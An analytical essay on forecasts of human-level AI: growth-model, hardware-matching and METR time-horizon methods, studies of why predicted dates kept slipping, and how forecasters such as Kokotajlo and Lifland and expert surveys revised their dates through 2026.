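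Economists can explain both the long acceleration in growth and the recent steadiness. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) observes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, and argues that theories in which growth causes faster growth can explain this once they include the demographic transition. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post on the same question, explains that if new ideas become harder to find, even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. For growth to accelerate, extra output must also produce extra people. It did for most of history but no longer does, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 needs no special explanation.

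This reading explains why the hyperbola failed and how it might come back. Industrial machines replaced muscle but, as Slate Star Codex put it, "tractors can't invent things". AI systems that could do research would restore the feedback loop, because money could buy more researchers directly, without anyone having to bear and raise them. Output would fund machines, which would produce ideas that raise output further. But 2047 still isn't a reliable date, because Roodman's curve is fitted to a world in which the loop depended on human births. It doesn't show when machines will be able to take over or how fast the new loop would run.

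Roodman does not expect infinite growth either, because innovations take time to spread. In a version of the model he tried where growth uses up natural resources, output shot up as before, then collapsed to almost nothing when the resources ran out. He takes the explosion as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could suddenly grow or shrink, with AI the most plausible cause of sudden growth. The forum post replaces infinity with an attainable threshold, growth of 30% a year, and reports a 50% chance of reaching it by 2043 under Roodman's model.

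### Matching the hardware of the brain

Hardware matching starts from computers. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs and works out when a computer of a set price will perform as many. If such a computer manages C operations per second in a starting year, its speed doubles every D years, and the brain needs B operations per second, then:

date = starting year + D × log₂(B / C)

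The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the target level divided by the current level. Solomonoff's 1985 estimate used a related method, with the whole community of computer scientists as the target.

Estimating the brain's computing power is the hard part. In the late 1990s Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on the connections between neurons. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that every connection performs 200 calculations per second.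 This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's figure.

Each method has an obvious weakness. Moravec assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and that a program that copies what the retina does captures everything that matters. Kurzweil assumes that one event at a connection equals one calculation. His number is far too high if much of that activity is redundant, and far too low if a single neuron does complicated processing of its own.

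A worked example with round numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a $1,000 computer performed 10⁹ operations per second in 2000.

| Brain's operations per second | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 18 months | Date if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 16.6 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁷ | 26.6 | 2040 | 2053 |

The two rows differ by a factor of a thousand, which is almost exactly ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Ten doublings take fifteen years at the faster pace and twenty at the slower one, so even a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by at most twenty years. This is why Moravec and Kurzweil could disagree by a factor of two hundred and still expect cheap machines with the power of a brain within a decade or so of each other. The two minorities at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described disagreed more, with estimates 23 doublings apart,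 or about 35 years at 18 months per doubling.

The forecaster's choice of price has the same effect. Allowing $1 million for the computer instead of $1,000 buys a thousand times as much computing power, which brings the date forward by ten doublings. No single price is the right one, because a researcher running one experiment might pay hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas an employer comparing the machine with a worker would care about the cost per hour. Two forecasters who agree on every technical fact can still be fifteen years apart if one is pricing a laboratory's computer and the other a desktop.

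The hardware predictions in these forecasts have held up fairly well. Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s, and in 2022 Nvidia sold a $1,599 graphics card that could perform about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second, close to his estimate for the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. At ordinary precision, his forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about a hundred, or nearly seven doublings.

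The method fails because it assumes that a computer with enough operations per second will think, or will do so soon afterwards. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011. By Kurzweil's standard it had the raw power of a brain, but nobody knew how to program it to hold a conversation. Large language models began to do that convincingly about a decade later, after researchers had found better designs and trained them on huge amounts of text. At best, therefore, forecasters can use hardware matching to estimate when a lack of computing power will stop being an obstacle. Even that estimate holds only if the programs are about as efficient as the brain, because the hardware a program needs depends on its efficiency.

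### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast depends on computers improving for decades, which he justifies with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He holds that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. He argues that when one kind of hardware reaches its limits, the pressure to improve leads to a replacement, and he counts five kinds since 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law covers only the fifth, so in his view its end would not stop the trend.

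Kurzweil also claims that the doublings speed up. By his figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. Even growth of this type need not reach infinity at a definite date, so Kurzweil, unlike von Foerster, had to choose which point on the curve to call the singularity.

Kurzweil based his date on when new computers would outperform all human brains combined by a large multiple. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the mid-2040s, and assumed that the world would then spend about $10¹² a year on computers. That would buy a billion such machines, with a combined speed of 10³⁵ calculations per second. He put the human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains would total 10²⁶. The machines built in a single year would therefore have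 a billion times the computing power of the human race, a change he judged large enough to call a singularity. If he had chosen a multiple of a million instead, the date would have been ten doublings earlier, which is 2035 if computing power doubles every year.

The weakest point in the law is the step from one kind of hardware to the next. Five past replacements show that this step can happen, but five is a small number, and Kurzweil identified them in hindsight. The argument does not establish what will follow silicon chips or when it will be ready. A ten-year gap between technologies would barely show on a chart covering a century, but it would delay the predicted event by ten years.

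Kurzweil has also applied the law to medicine. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened. In 2024 he said that by 2029 people who look after themselves would gain a year of life expectancy for every year that passed. Medicine depends partly on computing, but it also depends on trials in which researchers must wait to see whether patients live longer, so a doubling time measured on chips does not automatically apply to it.

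### Extending the length of tasks

The newest method measures what AI systems do, and so avoids any estimate of the brain. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

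chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / h)^β)

L is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, so the horizon doubled about every five months. METR fits a line through many models instead of two, and the doubling time depends on where the line starts. It is 196 days for the full series since 2019 but 89 days for models released since 2024.

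METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had evaluated in March. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve) takes log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4, doublings. The forecast date is therefore March 2026 plus about 3.4 times the doubling time.

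| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 3.4 doublings | 50% horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | About 10 months | January 2027 |
| About 4 months | UK AI Security Institute, for METR's 80% horizon | About 14 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR, full series since 2019 | About 22 months | January 2028 |

Even the older, slower trend (the third figure in the table's first column) reaches month-long tasks within two years. Errors in the starting level have little effect on the forecast date. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An error of that size shifts the date by a third of a doubling time, or one to two months. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so it grows with the length of the forecast.

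The starting figure is uncertain, however. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure. If the true horizon was 32 hours, month-long tasks are one doubling closer than the table shows. The same limit makes it hard to tell whether the trend has since sped up or slowed down. Longer tasks would settle this, but METR needs many of them, and each takes a skilled person days or weeks to complete.

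Forecasters also have to choose a success rate. A model that fails half the time at a month's work may be of little use to an employer who cannot easily check the result. If a forecaster requires 80% reliability and the horizon at that level is a fifth as long, reaching the target takes 2.3 more doublings, which adds about seven months at the fastest rate in the table and fifteen at the slowest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that can be scored. Much of a month's work in an office consists of finding out what the task is and adapting when people change what they want.

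If the trend holds and carries over to real work, however, the 50% horizon would reach a working year (2,000 hours) after seven doublings, between late 2027 and the end of 2029. It would reach a forty-year career (80,000 hours) after just over twelve doublings, between 2029 and late 2032. On an exponential trend, even a very demanding threshold adds only a few years. The disagreement is about whether a trend measured on tasks of minutes and hours will continue through tasks thousands of times longer, which may require abilities that short tasks don't test.

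A model that completes month-long tasks would not amount to a singularity. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons as one step in forecasting its "automated coder" milestone. A horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, would make an intelligence explosion easier to imagine, because much AI research consists of projects that last weeks, but it doesn't measure how much each generation of AI would improve on the last.

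## Why have the dates so often been pushed back?

Published dates for human-level AI seem to have moved later mostly because new forecasters gave later dates than earlier forecasters had, and only sometimes because forecasters changed their minds. Researchers have tested several explanations. The evidence did not support the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. There is better evidence that optimists are more likely than sceptics to publish a date.

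### Three ways a date can move

Forecasters sometimes revise their own dates. I. J. Good moved his central estimate from 1978 to 1994, and the AI Futures Project has changed its dates since publishing its scenario *AI 2027* in 2025.

Forecast dates can move later even if no forecaster revises a prediction. Suppose a new forecaster each year predicts that AI will arrive in twenty years. The 1970 forecaster names 1990 and the 2000 forecaster names 2020, so the newest date moves one year later every year.

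A group's median forecast can also shift without anyone changing their mind. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2090, their median is 2040. If the two most optimistic skip the next survey and the others answer as before, the median rises to 2060. The wording of the question can have a similar effect. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports modest evidence that people give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a given year than when asked in which year it will reach a given probability. A later median is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become more pessimistic.

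### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested two common explanations on 257 predictions made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered them from the literature. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

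One of the two explanations was that forecasters always place AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, a distance at which their work seems important but nobody can prove them wrong during their current careers. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

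Even at face value, the cluster is modest, since about two thirds of the predictions fell outside it and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Armstrong also chose the window after seeing the data. In *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 blog post on the same collection, he started from the stereotype that new technology is twenty to thirty years away, found that it did not quite fit, and settled on fifteen to twenty-five. A window chosen to fit the data will usually contain more predictions than one fixed in advance.

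### The spreadsheet error

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on an error, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It did record how each person had arrived at a date, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". This apparently covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. The number of predictions with this entry was 62, the same as the number of supposed experts.

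As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who published a quotation that Minsky denied saying, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert. Grace found only about ten obviously misclassified entries, but she thought they were enough to make the result worthless as evidence about experts.

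Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecasters' occupations.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He still saw a tendency to favour ten to twenty-five years in every group except "others". But this window is 50% wider than the original one and contains about the same share of the predictions, so they are less tightly clustered than they first seemed. Only about a quarter of the predictions by AI researchers who do not specialise in AGI fall within the window.

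The resemblance between the failed predictions and the rest is also misleading, because short forecasts fail first. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates this with an invented example much like this one. In each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2011, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. So if the failures in a real collection have the same pattern as the whole collection, recent forecasters must have chosen different distances from their predecessors, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

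Several of the study's findings still hold after these corrections. The experts disagreed widely, and some predictions still cluster loosely 10 to 25 years ahead. The error doesn't affect the test of the end-of-life explanation, because that test doesn't depend on who was an expert.

### What the cleaned data show

AI Impacts also edited the collection, removing survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adding a few predictions that the collectors had missed. The edited collection, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, contains 65 predictions.

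A direct comparison of old and new forecasts then gave some support to the conclusion that Armstrong and Sotala had reached through a faulty analysis. People who wrote before 2000 and people who wrote later expected AI in a similar number of years. For any given number of years, the shares of the two groups who expected AI by then differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the predicted number of years to AI was only 0.13. This fits the pattern in which new forecasters keep predicting AI the same number of years ahead, so the predicted date gets later. But most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another, so they show little about longer trends.

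Six forecasts from before 1980 all put AI less than thirty years ahead, and thirty years was the median distance in the collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (½)⁶, or 1.6%. So the earliest public forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones.

Forecasts that keep putting the event the same number of years away suggest, but do not prove, that forecasters are ignoring what has happened in the meantime. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable starting beliefs give the same expected wait even after years have passed without the event.

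### Do people predict AI for the end of their own lives?

The other explanation that Armstrong and Sotala tested began with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk in Linz, Austria, Maes compared the dates they gave for this with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case. Maes had not kept her data, but Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, turned her observation into a law and named it after her and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed something similar.

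Kelly's formal version is weaker than the story. He claimed only that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's expected lifetime, without specifying how close to the end. When he collected predictions of the singularity, he found that about half of the forecasters, rather than most, expected to live to see it, even though he had assumed that everyone would live to be 100.

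Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim that the dates cluster around the forecaster's death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) dated AI to within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and some would have done so by chance.

AI Impacts used the forecasters' ages instead. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive when they turned eighty, a thirty-year-old would put it fifty years away and a seventy-year-old ten, and the correlation between age and the number of years until the predicted date would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

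The law may still apply to the people Maes studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* observes that copying a mind into a computer could save its owner from death, whereas human-level AI would not obviously do so. People hoping to be copied therefore have a stronger motive for wishful thinking. Nobody can check this against Maes's original data. For human-level AI, the result is evidence against fear of death as a major influence on predicted dates, but not against other kinds of wishful thinking, such as researchers' hope of completing their work.

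### What ordinary researchers expected in 1972

The famous early forecasts came from a few outspoken people, so the 1972 survey of computer scientists helps check whether the whole field kept promising AI in twenty years. Michie (1973) reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* in February 1973, as a poll taken "last year". He said 67 people were polled, while Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is not clear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

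Grace puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022, the latest date in the possible range. The respondents' actual median estimate may have been earlier, because the form seems to have offered only five options, with none between twenty and fifty years. Someone who expected AI in thirty-five years would have had to choose twenty or fifty.

Even so, these researchers were not obviously more optimistic than their successors. AI Impacts compared the poll with ten surveys since 2005, whose medians were commonly twenty to forty years away. The 1972 median was the third most distant of the eleven. Grace concludes that researchers have not simply predicted "twenty years" every year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956.

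The group's date nevertheless moved later. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, the median year by which participants gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 2050, according to an article that MIRI published in 2013. If the earlier median was 2022, the date moved 28 years later over 39 years, so the wait still became shorter. But the two polls asked different people different questions. The people at the 2011 conference were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the median leaves out five of the 35 respondents because they doubted, to varying degrees, that human-level AI would ever exist.

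MIRI judged in 2013 that the 1972 respondents had done "pretty well", since the most popular answer, "more than fifty years", looked likely to be right. That judgement is generous, because the answer covers any date from the 2020s onward. Michie claimed less for the poll, writing that there was no objective basis for a forecast and that he could only record samples of opinion.

### Computers became fast enough before anyone knew what to run on them

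Dates have also been pushed back because hardware matching is a weak method. When computers reached the chosen speed and did not think, the next forecaster had to allow more time. Armstrong and Sotala call hardware matching "Moore's law hence AI" and object that forecasters who used it often failed to show that AI needed no new ideas.

Better methods can matter more than faster chips. MIRI cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of about 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms roughly 43,000, so extrapolating only the speed of chips would have missed most of the gain.

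This explanation is well supported for forecasts that relied on hardware, because the computers arrived without the predicted intelligence. It can't explain every early date, since Armstrong and Sotala describe Good's 1962 forecast as based simply on his feelings.

### Insights have no timetable

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that needs only effort and money, which they call grind, from work that needs new ideas. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, at least for projects they are not directly involved in. New ideas are much harder to schedule, particularly when nobody knows which ones are missing. AI researchers usually predict progress in their own field, so they may also be prone to the optimism people show about their own projects, but nobody has shown that this explains their dates.

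In a well-known example from mathematics, recounted by MIRI, David Hilbert told an audience in the early 1920s that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He thought none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental (not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). Mathematicians proved the last result within a few years. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. Hilbert got the order backwards, even though he was one of the leading mathematicians of his time and could state each problem exactly.

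This explains why forecasts are unreliable, but not why so many dates have proved too early, since unpredictable ideas should sometimes arrive ahead of schedule. Part of the reason is that, until an event happens, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be proved wrong. A forecast of AI for 2200 could be 170 years too late, but nobody will know until AI arrives.

Whether forecasts seem too early or too late can depend on when they are checked. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, one named 1997, 28 named years from 1998 to 2056, and one answered "never". At the end of 1996, the only answers known to be wrong were the thirteen that were too early. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year, so 29 of the 43 answers, including "never", were too late. Simon,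 by contrast, had predicted the same event far too early.

Forecasts of smaller milestones have also missed in both directions. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* found that AI advanced faster than the surveyed experts had expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in playing games and controlling robots.

### Optimists publish more dates

A person who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than one who expects it in 150, because the news is more surprising and urgent. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several effects of this kind, including one introduced by the people who collected the predictions. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. An earlier version of the MIRI collection listed Kurzweil's side of the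 bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

To measure the bias, AI Impacts compared published predictions with surveys of similar people, who had less reason to seek attention. In one set of interviews, the median date from AI researchers was eleven years later than in the published predictions of comparable researchers, while the median from AGI researchers was two years earlier. A survey of people outside AI gave a date 23 years later. The surveys gave later dates in about half of the seven comparisons, and the rest showed little difference. AI Impacts put the overall gap at around a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another. This is direct evidence for the bias, but the groups were only roughly matched, and the effect is too small to explain forecasts that missed by forty years.

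Optimists may also be more likely to become experts, because people who think human-level AI is near have more reason to work on it. In predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats this gap as a likely upper limit on the bias between the two groups, because some of it could come from knowledge that only the AGI researchers have.

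A field's forecasts can seem to move later because different people are giving dates. Armstrong notes in his blog post that no one in the collection gave a date more than fifty years away before the 1990s. Early sceptics usually claimed that AI was impossible, so the collectors had no year to record. Later sceptics more often put it a century or two away, and their answers pushed the average later even if the optimists' dates had not changed.

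The people making optimistic forecasts also changed over time. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists had never forecast AI by 1980 themselves, so they were not pushing back their own date when they named dates in the twenty-first century.

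### Changing milestones, late feedback and money

Some early researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect, according to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes. By the time Deep Blue won, computer scientists no longer thought so, and its win did not count as human-level AI. Critics call this moving the goalposts. It could equally reflect a discovery that chess does not need most of what people use their intelligence for. In either case, a forecaster who adopts a harder milestone will give a later date even without expecting slower progress.

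The change of opinion about chess is well documented, but nobody has measured how much such changes moved the dates. Armstrong and Sotala counted forecasts of partial AI, human-level AI and superintelligence as forecasts of the same event, so their data cannot be used to measure this.

Forecasters also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Psychologists have found that experts perform best at repeated tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AI in twenty-five years may have retired before the result is known. Armstrong and Sotala therefore expected AI forecasts to be poor even before they examined the data. Their argument is plausible, but its evidence comes from other professions, and they did not compare AI forecasters who received feedback with those who did not. Many long-range forecasts are also too vague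 to score, as Muehlhauser (2019) found when he tried to check them for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Muehlhauser attributes AI researchers' caution in the mid-1970s partly to the failure of early promises. When interest in AI revived in the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues against claiming too much. The earlier failures had made them less willing to name a year, which left public forecasting to people who had not lived through those failures.

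Money could push forecast dates earlier or later. A researcher who needs a grant has a reason to promise results soon, while one who fears restrictions has a reason to describe the risks as remote. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 meeting on Lake Como where Michie, McCarthy and others discussed the social effects of machine intelligence. The participants said it was too early to speculate about those effects, which Powell argues was disingenuous and partly a response to threats to their funding. Her evidence concerns how researchers talked about the consequences of AI, so we can only guess whether similar pressures changed the dates they gave for its arrival.

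## How have AI forecasts moved since 2020, and how accurate have they been?

Since 2020 most published dates for human-level AI have moved earlier, after decades in which they tended to move later. The main exceptions came in 2025, when some forecasters who had expected human-level AI very soon moved their dates a few years later. Almost none of the forecast dates has arrived, so their accuracy can't be judged yet. But the same forecasters also predicted smaller things, such as test scores and company revenues, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

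### Daniel Kokotajlo's medians

Few forecasters have as complete a record of their forecasts as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median forecasts from 2018 to January 2026, and the group has published further revisions since.

| When | What he was dating | Median | Reason on record |
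|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machine intelligence on a par with people | About 2070 (inferred) | None |
| Early 2020 | Human-level machine intelligence | About 2050 (inferred) | None |
| November 2020 | The "point of no return" | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | None, though he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | A colleague's argument about the gap between tests and real work |
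| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | A conversation with another forecaster |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | 2030, then December 2030 | Events slower than in his scenario *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (had been late 2029) | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (had been about the end of 2028) | METR's report on Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project worked out the first two dates afterwards. In 2018 Kokotajlo entered a 30% chance by 2040 on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. Neither probability determines a median date, because a forecaster who gives 40% to the next twenty years could spread the rest over centuries.

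The biggest drop, from about 2050 to 2030 within a year, coincided with a switch to forecasting the point of no return, the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That moment could come before AI matches people at everything. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the first language model to attract wide attention, a few months before the drop, which may have mattered. The record contains no reason for the drop or for the moves to 2029 and 2027, so his largest revisions are the least explained.

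His forecasts have been much steadier since then. From November 2020 to January 2026 every median on the list fell between 2027 and 2030, so the wait shrank from about ten years to about five. This differs from the old pattern in which AI always stays the same number of years away, although he wasn't always forecasting exactly the same event.

### What changed after *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might progress from 2025 through 2027, taking over coding and then AI research until it reaches superintelligence. By its publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year.

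In early 2026, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* confused the most likely year with the median when they reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that they had compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model. They also mistook the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, which the model's website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's own. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

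Kokotajlo had said his earlier move, from 2027 to 2028, was mainly due to the "benchmarks and gaps" method of Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. This method estimates when AI will reach the top of a set of tests, then adds time for each way in which real work is harder than the tests. He admitted that events such as an apparent slowdown in pretraining (when a model learns from huge amounts of text) had probably made him more willing to accept the argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the newspapers had misread, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* did. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how far AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

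Three months after publishing that model, the group moved its dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to four, because new models had stayed on METR's faster trend. He also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability from three working years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had greatly impressed him. A requirement one-third as long takes about 1.6 (log₂ 3) fewer doublings to reach, which at four months each brings the date forward by roughly six months. About a third of Kokotajlo's roughly 18-month revision may therefore reflect a new opinion about what the job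 requires rather than a faster trend.

Lifland has been more candid than most about why his forecasts changed. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because he suspected that people who work on AI tend to expect it too soon. In July 2022 he moved it to 2050 after he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests. By January 2024 it was 2038, though he no longer remembers exactly why. He moved it to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates, and to 2031 by April 2025. He then moved it later, to 2033, after corrections to the project's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to 2035 after early results from the new model. Some of these changes were responses to evidence. Adopting colleagues' views can also be reasonable, but it is odd for someone who had earlier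 discounted those views as biased.

### The revision of November 2026

In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project considers this milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The post also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

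Their biggest reason was a report that METR published on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

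Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in those the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates were later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

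The February date deserves little weight. The model gave a probability under 4% to something that then seems to have happened, which may reflect chance, a measurement that is too high, or an error in the model. If the model is wrong, the few simulations that happened to match in November are a poor guide to the following months. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but several rely on self-reported figures from Anthropic or its employees.

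Even readers who take METR's findings seriously have hesitated to go as far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed the METR report but later objected that it concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will become superb at AI research. They doubt that other skills will quickly follow, since companies may be slow to collect the necessary data from other kinds of work, and the report gives them no reason to change their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*) agrees that dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also questions why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

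The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments do, the lack of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 would not prove the forecast wrong.

### Surveys, panels and Metaculus

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups, drawn from researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Its surveys define high-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform people at every task. The median forecast for its arrival was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that the median was 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the next survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in 2026, it was 2042. After barely changing for six years, the median moved eighteen years earlier in little more than two. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

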